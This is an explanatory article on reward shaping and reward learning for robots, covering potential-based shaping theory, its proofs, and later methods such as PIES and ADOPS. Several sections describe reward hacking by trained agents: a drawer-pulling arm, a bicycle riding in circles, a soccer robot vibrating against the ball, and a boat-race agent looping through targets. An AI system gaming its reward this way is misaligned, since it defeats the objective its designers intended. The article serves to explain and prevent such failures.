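# Reward Shaping and Reward Learning for Robots: Methods and Failures

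## What is a reward function, and why is a success signal often not enough?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The reward is a number the program receives after each action, and the reward function is the rule that computes it. For a robot, this rule stands in for the task, because the learning algorithm has no other information about what a person wants done. Good reward functions are hard to write, and two lines of research try to address this. Reward shaping adds rewards that guide the program towards completing the task. Reward learning replaces the hand-written rule with one that a program infers from data, such as demonstrations or human judgements.

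Consider a running example: a robot arm in front of a three-drawer cabinet is told to open the middle drawer.

### The basic concepts

At each time step, the state s consists of the angles of the arm's joints, the position of its gripper, and how far out each drawer is. (A real robot must infer the state from observations, such as camera images.) The arm takes an action a, such as a small movement of the gripper. The world moves to a new state s′, and the reward function R(s, a, s′) returns a number. The policy π is the robot's rule for choosing actions. An episode is one attempt, from the starting position to success or a time limit, and a trajectory is the record of what happened in it.

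The learner tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Suppose the arm receives a reward of 1 when the drawer opens, and γ is 0.99. Measured from the start of the episode, the return is about 0.61 if the drawer opens on the 50th step and about 0.37 if it opens on the 100th. Discounting therefore favours a quick opening even without an explicit reward for speed.

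Two further quantities measure how good a situation is under a given policy. The state value V is the average return from state s onwards, and the action value Q is the average return if the robot first takes action a and then follows the policy:

V^π(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, then follow π]

Q^π(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a, then follow π]

When the gripper has closed on the middle handle, V is high, and "pull" has a higher Q than "let go". Given the Q values of the best possible policy, a robot could take the action with the highest Q in every state, so many algorithms estimate V or Q from experience.

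### Sparse and dense rewards

The simplest reward for the drawer task is 1 when the middle drawer is open and 0 at every other step. This is a sparse reward. It stays close to the instruction, but the learner gets no information from it until its first success.

That can take a very long time. If success needs ten correct choices in a row among four options, random trying succeeds about once in 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 attempts. Every failure gets the same reward of 0, whether the arm went wrong at the first choice or the tenth. *Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026) capped each attempt by a small tabletop arm at 800 control steps, or about 48 seconds. At that rate, 1,048,576 attempts would take about 583 days without a pause. This calculation is only an illustration, because many different motions will open a real drawer, which improves the odds, but a real attempt also involves hundreds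 of small movements rather than ten choices.

Sparse rewards work when the robot already succeeds now and then. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) describes QT-Opt, a grasping system whose only training label was whether each grasp worked. Its developers overcame the exploration problem by using scripted policies to supply some successes to learn from. Seven robots gathered data over a few months. Trained on that stored data, the system grasped unfamiliar objects 86% of the time, and a further 28,000 grasps raised the figure to 96%. So the difficulty depends on both how rarely the robot is rewarded and how far its starting behaviour is from success.

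After a success, the learner still has to work out which actions led to it. This is the credit assignment problem. The arm may have brushed the top handle, backed off, gripped the middle handle and pulled, but it receives only a single 1 at the end. A simple learning method moves the estimated value of each state towards r + γV(s′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. After the first success, only the state just before the opening gains value. When the arm next reaches that state, the one before it gains a little, so value spreads back to earlier states over many episodes. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) also note in their survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, that the final signal cannot distinguish a step that advanced the task from one that changed nothing or undid earlier progress.

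A dense reward arrives on most steps and signals progress before the task is done. For the drawer, it might increase as the gripper gets closer to the middle handle, and then with each centimetre the drawer opens. In the ten-choice puzzle, a signal after each correct choice reduces the search from about a million attempts to at most forty tries, four for each choice. Credit assignment also becomes easier, since the reward arrives right after the action that earned it.

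Rewarding progress requires someone to define it, and the definition may be wrong. For example, if an open top drawer blocks the arm's path to the middle drawer's handle, the arm has to back away from the handle before it can reach it, but a reward for closeness penalises that move.

### Shaping, in animals and in robots

A shaping reward is an extra reward that a designer adds to the task reward to guide learning. *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning* (2018) gives the usual form of the combined reward as R(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′), where R is the task reward and F is the shaping reward. The paper traces the idea of shaping to the psychologist B. F. Skinner.

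Skinner ran into the sparse reward problem in 1943, when he and two students tried to teach a pigeon to knock a wooden ball down a toy bowling alley with its beak. They waited for a swipe to reward, but none came. So they began to reward anything like a swipe, at first just a glance at the ball, and then required closer and closer approximations. Within minutes the pigeon was bowling. According to Peterson, in *The World's First Look at Shaping*, the word "shaping" first appeared in print in a 1951 article by Skinner, which explained how to train a dog to raise its head. The trainer sights a horizontal line on the wall, rewards the dog whenever its head rises above the line, and then picks a higher line. In 1952, after a magazine asked for proof, Skinner had a Dalmatian "running up" a wall within 20 minutes, though Peterson credits some of this to luck, because Dalmatians are keen jumpers.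 As with the grasping robots, it helped that the learner started close to the goal.

Adding a reward to a formula differs from this in an important way. Skinner kept raising the standard, so a glance at the ball stopped earning food once the pigeon could do better, and by the end only the swipe paid. An added term F usually stays fixed for the whole of training, and the learner maximises the sum of both terms. The early approximations go on paying, and the largest total may belong to behaviour that never finishes the task. (Shaping rewards that come from a potential function, a score for each state, can avoid this under certain conditions.)

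Changing the difficulty of the task is closer to what Skinner did. An engineer might start with the drawer already ajar and close it a little further as the arm improves. *ENPIRE* (2026), a system in which coding agents run experiments on real robots, does something similar for delicate jobs such as inserting a pin. It resets the robot to the start of the hardest phase, so that the robot practices the part where it most needs practice.

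### When the reward and the task come apart

The intended objective is what the designer or user wants the robot to do, whether or not anyone has written it down. For example, someone who asks a robot to open the middle drawer also wants the other two drawers to stay shut and the handle to stay attached.

A proxy reward is the reward that training uses in place of that objective. For example, an engineer might give the arm 1 point for every centimetre the middle drawer moves outwards.

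Misspecification is a mismatch between the proxy reward and the intended objective, and it exists before the robot moves. The engineer's formula subtracts nothing when the drawer slides back in, so it rewards outward movement rather than an open drawer.

Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the proxy reward without serving the intended objective. For example, if a robot arm earns one point for each centimetre it pulls a drawer outward and loses none for pushing it back, then with enough training it pulls the drawer out 10 centimetres, pushes it back and repeats this. Twenty pulls earn 200 points, whereas opening the drawer fully, by 30 centimetres, earns 30.

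A misspecified reward does not always lead to hacking. An arm that never happens to push the drawer back in may still learn to open it properly under the same flawed formula. Some failures also have causes other than the reward. If the drawer stays shut and the return is low, the arm has probably not learned yet, and more training or a better learning method may help. But more training against the same reward will probably make matters worse if the return is already high while the drawer is still shut.

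### Where rewards come from, and what a real robot adds

Most rewards start as code written by a person or a language model. This code needs numbers as input. In a simulator, the reward function can look up the drawer's position, but Zhang and colleagues point out that outside a simulator such variables are usually noisy, incomplete or unavailable. Rewards can also come from demonstrations. If a person shows the robot how to open the drawer, a program can treat later moments in the recording as closer to success than earlier ones. People can also give feedback on the robot's own attempts, for instance by saying which of two went better. Such comparisons are easier to collect than exact scores, but they must still be converted into a number that the learner can maximise. Finally, a vision-language model, which is trained on images or video together with text, can evaluate a recording.

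None of these is clearly best. In *CoRe*, Ni, Lu and Cai (2026) describe hand-written rewards as hard to specify and rewards learned from preferences as prone to inefficient, unstable training, and they combine the two.

The only real test of a reward, whatever its source, is to train on it, which can be slow and damaging on a physical robot. Early in training, the robot's nearly random movements wear out its motors, and a legged robot that has not learned to balance damages itself by falling. *The Open Ant* (2026), which presents a robot for reinforcement learning research, lists motors, gearboxes and structural parts among the things that must withstand this exploration. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that learning to walk usually takes tens of millions of samples, which could mean months on a real robot, but it also cites a method that needed only five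 minutes of data. Training in simulation avoids the wear, but a policy may exploit errors in the simulated physics.

Even routine practice wastes robot time. Telrandhe and Sharma logged time, joint travel and calls for human help while their arm moved a cube into a tray and back. In the first ten-minute session, it succeeded in 6 of 11 attempts, and the failures took up 56% of its moving time. These policies had been trained on demonstrations and were no longer learning, so an arm that was still exploring would presumably waste more.

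Each new attempt also requires a reset. Once the arm has opened a drawer, something has to close it before the arm can try again. A simulator does this instantly, but in a laboratory it takes a person, a second mechanism or a second skill. In the experiments of *CRONOS* (2026), a benchmark for robot learning with few or no resets, objects gradually scattered until the robot could no longer reach them. From then on the reward was always zero, and a person had to step in. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, note that relying on human supervisors limits how long and how widely robots can train, because people get tired and cost money.

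Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of resets in a simulated task where a three-fingered hand moved an object to a target position. With exact state information and a hand-written reward, the learner needed about 200,000 samples with resets and 500,000 without. From camera images, it needed about 800,000 with resets and never reached the required accuracy without them. Policies trained without resets could also score well during training but do badly from a fresh start, probably because the hand had spent most of its training near the goal. An arm that collects reward by staying beside an open drawer would likewise have little experience of other situations.

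The last difficulty is knowing whether the robot succeeded. Laboratories have often avoided this problem by adding equipment, such as the motion capture and door sensor that Zhu and colleagues mention. Without such equipment, a detector has to judge success from camera images, and even a simple check can go wrong. Telrandhe and Sharma's detector only had to tell whether the cube was in the tray, but it needed three corrections. Perspective made a cube in the tray appear to lie outside the tray's outline. A cube in mid-air could look as if it were in the tray, so the detector now waits for the cube to stay still for 15 frames. The arm also hid the tray at the moment of release, so an attempt now also counts as a success if the gripper opens at roughly the right angle and the cube has left the table. This last rule is itself a proxy, because a cube that the arm had knocked to the floor might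 also satisfy it.

Large pretrained models could in principle replace such hand-made checks, but *RoboReward* (January 2026), a benchmark for these models, still found them far worse at assigning rewards to robot behaviour than at judging images or text.

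## When does a shaping reward leave the best behaviour unchanged?

A shaping reward is safe if adding it doesn't change which policies have the highest return. Researchers call this property policy invariance, and many natural bonuses lack it. In one case, a simulated bicycle that earned a bonus for riding towards its goal learned to ride in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a family of shaping rewards that avoid this failure, and most later work on shaping builds on their theorem.

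### The theorem and its proof

The designer first gives each state a score Φ(s), the potential. The shaping reward for a move from s to s′ is the discounted change in that score:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the learner's discount factor. For the drawer task, Φ might be minus the gripper's distance from the middle handle. Direct shaping, as *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* describes it, instead gives Φ itself as the shaping reward at every step. With direct shaping, an arm that stops beside the handle can collect a bonus for closeness as long as it stays there, whereas potential-based shaping rewards improvement.

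The theorem applies to Markov decision processes, the standard model in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. If Φ stays fixed, R + F and R have the same optimal policies.

To see why, add up the shaping rewards along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, …, with the usual discounting:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens at every later state. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After T steps only two terms are left:

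γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. The total shaping reward is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the robot's starting state.

The same result holds for action values. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the 1999 paper, derives it from the Bellman equation, which ties the best achievable value of an action to the values available one step later:

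Q\*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)]

The maximum is over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The middle terms equal F, so this is the Bellman equation for the shaped task, and its solution is Q′(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s). In any given state, shaping subtracts the same amount, Φ(s), from the value of every action, so the best action is unchanged.

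The identity holds for every policy, so potential-based shaping preserves the whole ranking of policies from a given starting state and the differences between their returns. A policy that falls 0.1 short of the best return in the shaped task also falls 0.1 short in the original. Without discounting (γ = 1), the proof also requires that every policy eventually reach an end state that yields no further reward, and that Φ be zero there.

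### A robot two steps from its goal

Suppose a robot stands two steps from a goal that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, with discount factor γ = 0.9. If the robot goes straight to the goal, it receives the reward on the second step, for a discounted return of 0.9. If it steps back and forth forever, its return is 0.

Now a designer adds a bonus of 1 for each step closer, with no penalty for stepping back. Going straight earns 1 on the first step and 2 on the second, for a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. Going back and forth earns 1 on every other step, for a total of 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 5.26, so the best policy now never reaches the goal.

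With Φ = −distance, the shaping reward is 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1 for the first step closer, 0.9 × (−2) + 1 = −0.8 for the step back, and 0 + 1 = 1 for the last step into the goal.

| Reward | Going straight | Looping forever |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task reward only | 0.9 | 0 |
| With 1 added per step closer | 2.8 | 5.26 |
| With potential Φ = −distance | 2.9 | 2 |

Both returns in the last row are exactly 2 above those in the first, and 2 is −Φ at the starting position.

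A single loop can still earn positive shaping reward. Stepping forward and back yields 1.1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.38. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) points out that people sometimes overstate the theorem by claiming that a cycle generates no shaping reward. The loop does, however, leave the total shaping reward unchanged. It returns the robot to where it started two steps later, so the remaining shaping reward is worth 2 × 0.81 = 1.62 instead of 2, and the 0.38 exactly makes up the difference. The loop also delays the goal, reducing its value from 0.9 to 0.73.

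Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, a set of lecture slides, notes that practitioners sometimes leave γ out of the formula and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the shaping reward. The proof then fails for discounted tasks, because shaping no longer adds the same amount to every policy. In the example, the shaping would total 1.9 for going straight and 0.53 for looping, a difference that happens to favour the goal.

### What the necessity half claims

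The 1999 theorem also has a converse. If no Φ produces a given F, then for some combination of transition probabilities and task reward, the learner's best policy with F added is suboptimal for the original task. Ng and colleagues say that shaping with such an F may lead to suboptimal policies unless the designer makes further assumptions about the task.

Under the converse, other bonuses can still be harmless in some tasks. If the reward for reaching the goal in the example were 4 instead of 1, the plain bonus for stepping closer would be harmless, since going straight would return 5.5 and looping 5.26. But the designer would have to know this in advance, and the goal reward needed depends on details such as γ. With γ = 0.99, it would be about 49. The potential-based form is the only additive form that is safe without such knowledge.

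Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant also leaves the best behaviour unchanged, as in utility theory. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result to the case where the designer knows the task, characterising all the reward transformations that preserve that task's optimal policies.

### Shaping as a choice of starting values

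If the total shaping is the same whatever the robot does, it may seem odd that shaping helps at all. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explained how it does. The proof concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table with one estimate for each pair of state and action. After each step, it moves the entry for that pair by a fraction α of an error:

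error = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Suppose two learners train on the same experience. The shaped learner starts with a table Q₀ and receives r + F. The other starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only r. In the two-step example, with Q₀ = 0, the shaped learner's error on its first step forward is 1.1 + 0 − 0 = 1.1. The other learner's table starts at −2 for the current position and −1 for the next, so its error is 0 + 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1.

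By induction, the two learners' errors stay equal at every update. Suppose all updates so far have changed the two tables by equal amounts. Then the unshaped learner's entries still exceed the shaped learner's by Φ. This difference adds γΦ(s′) to the unshaped learner's next error through the value of the next state, and −Φ(s) through the value of the current state. These terms sum to F, which the shaped learner receives as a reward, so the two errors are equal and the tables again change by equal amounts.

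The two tables differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state, so any rule that picks actions by comparing their values gives both learners the same action probabilities. Such rules include always taking the highest-valued action, taking it except for occasional random choices (ε-greedy), and softmax.

A potential affects learning speed because it works like a first guess at the values, which experience then corrects. Learning takes less experience if the guess is good and more if it is bad. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that, in tasks with a goal, the time to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the starting values are too low, but grows only polynomially if they are optimistic and the environment is deterministic. For small discrete tasks, Wiewiora advised setting the starting values in the table directly instead of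 using shaping.

That advice is harder to follow when a robot's value estimates come from a neural network, because setting the network's initial output for each state is awkward. Bahrpeyma also cautions against assuming that the equivalence holds for nonlinear function approximators, such as neural networks.

### Choosing the potential

The equivalence suggests that Φ should approximate V\*, the value of each state under the best policy. If Φ = V\* exactly, the best action in each state has value 0 under the shaped reward, and every worse action has a negative value.

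Ng and colleagues built such approximations by hand. In one grid world, each step gave a reward of −1 and a move succeeded with probability 0.8, so they estimated the number of steps remaining as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In another, the learner had to collect flags in order, and the potential depended on how many it already had. The same method works for the drawer. Suppose the arm needs about 60 steps to reach the handle, grip it and pull, divided equally among the three stages, and each step gives a reward of −1. If the arm is on average halfway through its current stage, then Φ is −50 before it reaches the handle, −30 while it is trying to grip and −10 while it pulls.

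A good potential can still fail if it does not match the learner's starting values. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gave a Q-learner the perfect potential V\* on a 25-by-25 grid. With starting values of 0 it converged quickly, although its performance took many more steps to stabilise. With starting values of −1 or 1 it did not converge within 100,000 steps. If every action starts at 1 and the shaped rewards are at most 0, each action the learner tries looks worse than the untried ones, so it works through all the bad actions too. If every action starts at −1, the first one tried may rise above the rest even if it is poor, and the learner then repeats it.

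They fix this by adding a constant, b/(γ − 1), to the potential of every state except those that end an episode. This raises the reward for each ordinary step by b. The right choice is b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r, where Q₀ is the initial Q-value and r is the task reward for an ordinary step. On a grid where only the goal gave a reward, they tried initial Q-values of −1, 0 and 1. For each, only the matching b led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps.

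The results were less consistent when each step gave a reward of −1, with the matching shift producing either very fast learning or none within the training limit. With γ = 0.95 and starting values of 0, the added constant is −20, and the final step of an episode cancels it with a reward of +20. The learner received that reward for any ending, including the cut-off after 250 steps, so some runs kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had timed out.

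Müller and Kudenko also tested the shift with a neural network on two standard control problems, with ten training runs per setting. In Cart Pole, a cart must keep a pole upright, and each step pays 1. Shifts of zero or below led to faster and better learning than no shaping, while performance with shifts above zero was close to zero. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and each step costs 1. The network solved this task reliably only with shifts of 0 and 1, and it did best with 1, the value the formula gives when starting values are near zero. The potential in Mountain Car was the car's speed, which is an imperfect guide because the car has to slow down each time it turns round.

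A shift cannot fix every potential. With Φ = −distance and γ = 0.9, a robot ten steps from the goal gets a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−11) + 10 = 0.1 for stepping back and 1.9 for stepping forward. The ranking is right, but if a learner's values start at 0 and it happens to step back first, that action's value will rise. Müller and Kudenko show that any continuous potential gives some wrong signals of this kind for small enough changes. They instead used potentials that grow exponentially towards the goal. With the right shift, the shaping reward is then always negative for a step back, and it is positive for a step forward that multiplies the potential by more than 1/γ.

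### Endings, changing potentials and actions

The telescoping sum leaves a final term, γᵀΦ(s_T), which does not vanish if the episode ends after a few steps. The standard solution is to set Φ to zero in every state where an episode can end. In the earlier example of the robot two steps from its goal, if we subtract 2 from every potential, including the goal's, going straight earns 3.28 and looping earns 4, so the best policy again avoids the goal. If we then set Φ to zero at the goal, going straight earns 4.9, more than looping. Bahrpeyma credits Grześ (2017) with showing that violating this condition changes what the learner converges to, and warns that a learned potential will not meet it unless the designer imposes it.

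A potential may also change during training, for example because it comes from a model that is still improving. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the guarantee survives if the shaping reward uses the old potential for the state the robot leaves and the new one for the state it enters:

Fₖ(s, s′) = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

When the potential changes over time, the discounted sum of shaping rewards telescopes to −Φ₀(s₀), provided that the potentials stay bounded and episode endings are handled as usual. Wiewiora's equivalence no longer holds, because no single set of initial Q-values can reproduce a changing potential.

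Bahrpeyma's August 2026 review describes cases where this result does not hold. Many deep learning algorithms store past transitions and reuse them for training. If the program keeps the old Φ(s) from storage but computes Φ(s′) with the latest model, the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee is lost. Recomputing both with the same current potential restores the cancellation, but the learner then faces a new shaped task each time the model changes. If Φ depends on the learner's own value estimates, as it does in several methods, the proof applies to an enlarged system whose state includes the learner, and the best policy for that system may not be the best for the robot's task.

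Potentials can depend on actions too, with F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a). This lets a designer recommend "pull" over "wait" in the same state. But the shaped value is Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a), and the amount subtracted differs between actions. Suppose the true values are 0.9 for pulling and 0.8 for waiting, and the designer gives pulling a potential of 0.5 and waiting a potential of 0. The shaped values are then 0.4 and 0.8, so an arm that picks the action with the higher shaped value will wait. To get the right behaviour, the program has to add Φ(s, a) back before it compares actions.

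### Turning advice into a potential

People often find it easier to say "reward this move" than to score every state. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any such advice into a potential. Their method, dynamic potential-based advice, learns Φ(s, a) during training as the value function of the advice with its sign reversed. Once Φ has settled, it satisfies, on average,

Φ(s, a) = −advice + γΦ(s′, a′)

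and therefore γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals the advice. The learner receives the advice as its shaping reward, apparently with the theorem's protection. The inventors argued that if Φ starts at zero, there is nothing to add back when comparing actions.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found the error in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*. The amount to add back at time t is the current potential Φₜ(s, a), and the initial potential Φ₀(s, a) is correct only for the first state and action. If Φ₀ is used throughout, then once Φ has settled the learner is in effect maximising the task reward plus the raw advice, which potential-based shaping should prevent.

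They demonstrated this on a two-by-two grid, with an "expert" who gave a reward of 1 for moves away from the goal. Over 50 runs, the learner using the 2015 method did not converge to the optimal policy, and more exploration did not help. Adding back Φₜ fixed that, but the corrected learner was slower than one without advice, even when the advice was good. Positive advice makes Φ more and more negative. The latest value, which the program adds back, is therefore lower than the values that shaped earlier rewards, so the correction discourages the recommended moves.

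Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), does not change the reward. The learner estimates Q from the task reward, keeps Φ in a separate table, and takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a). The weight ξ falls from 1 to 0 during training, so the advice guides early exploration but has no effect by the end. PIES found the optimal policy despite the bad expert, and with good advice it beat the learner without advice on a 20-by-20 grid and on Cart Pole.

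The speed comparison is somewhat biased towards PIES, because Behboudian and colleagues chose how quickly ξ falls based on the quality of the advice. On the small grid, they phased out good advice over 50 episodes and bad advice over 5. A user who does not know whether the advice is good cannot choose the rate this way.

### Bonuses that depend on later actions

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these methods on a much harder problem, the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Its rewards are so rare that learners usually need a bonus for exploring. The baseline used random network distillation, which rewards learners for reaching unfamiliar states and can change which policy is best.

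An earlier fix, potential-based intrinsic motivation, adds exploration bonuses during an episode and subtracts them all at the end. An agent trained this way never obtained any reward in the game. The final deduction has to undo the discounting, so it grows exponentially with the length of the episode. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step requires a deduction of about 23,000 on the thousandth. An agent trained with a generalised version, which subtracts each bonus one step later, did learn, but it scored significantly worse than one trained with the plain exploration bonus. With PIES, the score was good at first but fell rapidly as the bonus approached zero halfway through training, and it did not recover.

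Forbes and colleagues proposed ADOPS, a method that changes a bonus only when the bonus would alter which actions are best. The learner separately estimates future task reward and future bonuses. If an action is worse for the task than the current policy, ADOPS lowers its bonus until the action is also worse overall. If the action is at least as good for the task, ADOPS raises its bonus where necessary to keep it at least as good overall.

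Suppose the current policy is worth 1 in task reward and 2 in future bonuses, for a total of 3. Another action is worth only 0.8 in task reward, but it earns a bonus of 1 now and 1.5 in discounted bonuses later, for a total of 3.3. ADOPS cuts the immediate bonus to just under 0.7, so that action's total falls just below 3.

ADOPS lets the total bonus depend on what the learner does, which the telescoping sum rules out. This does not contradict the 1999 converse, because ADOPS uses estimates of the task's own values, and a universal guarantee cannot assume that knowledge. The proof for ADOPS assumes that the estimates are accurate and that the learning algorithm never settles on a policy when changing a single action would be clearly better.

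All versions of ADOPS scored higher on average than the baseline, but Forbes and colleagues report a statistically significant improvement only for a version that phases in the correction gradually (p = 0.038, with 20 runs per method). The advantage over PIES was much clearer, with p-values below 0.0001. This is decent evidence that exact repayment of bonuses is poorly suited to long episodes, but it comes from one game, and a robot's value estimates may well be less accurate.

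### What the theorem does not guarantee

The theorem does not cover how fast a robot learns. Bahrpeyma's review separates the question of whether shaping preserves the solution, which has good answers, from the question of whether it makes the solution easier to find, which has only partial ones. Laud and DeJong show that learning time can depend on a small critical region of the task if informative rewards follow soon after the actions that earned them. Gupta and colleagues proved that some shaping choices reduce how much experience one type of exploration method needs. Neither result holds for every potential on every robot.

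The theorem also doesn't cover behaviour before learning has converged, which for a physical robot may be most of what anyone sees. For the arm that must back away from the middle handle to get round an open top drawer, the detour remains the best policy with Φ = −distance to the handle, because the arm later regains the shaping reward it loses by backing away. But an arm that has not yet discovered the detour may spend its first days pressing against the top drawer. If the engineers run out of time at that point, they are left with an arm that does this, even though shaping has not changed the best policy.

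Finally, the theorem does not correct mistakes in the task reward. Bahrpeyma stresses that the guarantee applies directly only when the shaping term is added to the task reward. If a learned reward replaces the task reward, the guarantee needs a separate proof. A learned progress score can safely serve as a fixed potential even if it is inaccurate, as long as the shaping term is added to a correct success reward and the potential is zero wherever an episode ends.

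In the drawer example, suppose the task reward is 1 for an open middle drawer, and the engineer uses the number of centimetres it is open as a potential, set to zero when the episode ends. Pulling the drawer out and pushing it back then gains the arm nothing over the episode. But if the task reward is the flawed one that rewards outward movement, repeated pulling is already the best policy before any shaping is added. Potential-based shaping would preserve that policy and, with a well-chosen potential, help the arm learn it sooner.

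## How do hand-written rewards go wrong?

Few robot rewards have potential-based shaping's guarantee that the best policy stays the same. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has relied on direct shaping, which can change the best policy. In practice, an engineer writes the reward as a sum of terms, trains a policy, watches what it does and edits the terms.

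### What a robot's reward looks like

*Isaac Sim-to-Real* (Dowdy and Chagas Vaz, 2026) gives the full reward for a walking policy on the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. A user commands a speed and a turning rate, and the policy sets target positions for the robot's 12 joints. The reward has five positive terms and fourteen penalties, each with its own weight. The table shows about half of these 19 terms.

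| What the term measures | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| Match with the commanded speed | 5 |
| Match with the commanded turning rate | 5 |
| Feet touching the ground in the right pattern | 10 |
| Time each foot spends in the air | 5 |
| Height of the feet, with a target of 8 cm | 5 |
| Change in action from one step to the next | −1.5 |
| Thigh touching something | −10 |
| Calf touching something | −1 |
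| Joint beyond its position limit | −100 |
| Square of the force on each foot | −0.00002 |

Only the first two terms define the task. The others specify a good gait or protect the hardware. The speed term is 5 × exp(−error), so a robot that matches the command exactly earns 5 per step, but one that stands still when the command is 1 metre per second earns 1.84.

The weights are hard to compare because the terms have different units. The foot-force term squares the force, so even a tiny weight can produce a large penalty. A force of 100 newtons gives a penalty of 0.2, and a stamp of 500 newtons gives a penalty of 5, equal to the reward for perfect speed tracking.

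Several reward terms are meant to prevent failures seen earlier. In previous training runs, the policy pushed joints to their limits for a single time step, so Dowdy and Chagas Vaz gave the joint-limit penalty a very large weight. They added the contact penalties because the robot's calves scraped the ground when it walked backwards. *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025) gives similar reasons for the gait terms it uses for humanoid robots. A reward for the time feet spend in the air discourages shuffling, and other terms discourage sliding feet and an overly wide stance.

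Training took about three hours with 4,096 simulated robots in parallel, so an engineer could try several sets of weights in a day. The policy then ran on the real robot without further training. The robot tracked speeds about as well as it did with the manufacturer's controller and stayed on its feet after three kicks of increasing force.

### Rewards that a robot can collect repeatedly

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated bicycle to balance and ride to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles. On a circle 60 metres across, half of each lap earns reward by bringing the bicycle about 60 metres closer to a distant goal, and the other half is not penalised.

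Ng and colleagues reported a similar problem with a soccer robot. Possession matters in soccer, so the designers rewarded the robot for touching the ball. It learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. OpenAI described an agent in a boat-racing game that circled through the same targets instead of finishing the race, and suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented this.

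In each case the learner could repeat the rewarded event. A designer can penalize the reverse movement, as potential-based shaping does, or reward each event only once per episode. If each event is rewarded only once, the policy must be able to observe whether it has already collected the reward. Otherwise, two situations that look identical to it will yield different rewards.

### Reaching the right number in the wrong way

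In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. The arm did not learn the task when it was rewarded only for a finished stack, so they added rewards for intermediate stages. At each step, the arm earned 0.125 for having its fingers near the brick, 0.25 for holding it and 1 for a finished stack, with distance-based rewards in between.

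To detect a grasp, the program checked whether the brick was at least 3 centimetres above the table, which should only be possible if the arm is holding it. But at one stage the program measured from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm earned the grasp reward by flipping the brick over. In another version, the arm lifted the brick, but with a grip unsuitable for stacking.

A third failure looks similar but has a different cause. The arm held on to the brick instead of stacking it, because the grasp reward stopped before the stacking reward began. Suppose this gap lasts five steps. The arm then loses 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 in reward, but a finished stack gives 0.75 more per step than holding the brick, so the arm recovers the loss within two steps. Stacking was probably still the best policy under this reward, and the arm had failed to find it.

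The arm learned the task with all the terms in place. Popov and colleagues also found that the reward for a finished stack was enough on its own if they started episodes at random points along successful trajectories. Learning then took about a million steps. Starting episodes this way avoids the flaws of intermediate rewards, but it requires a person or an existing policy that can already do the task.

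### Costs that the reward leaves out

Training gives a robot no reason to avoid a problem that its reward does not measure. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, describe a car that is rewarded for progress but not for passenger comfort, and so may learn to accelerate harshly. Similarly, a simulated robot can stamp its feet without breaking anything, so Dowdy and Chagas Vaz added the penalty on foot force.

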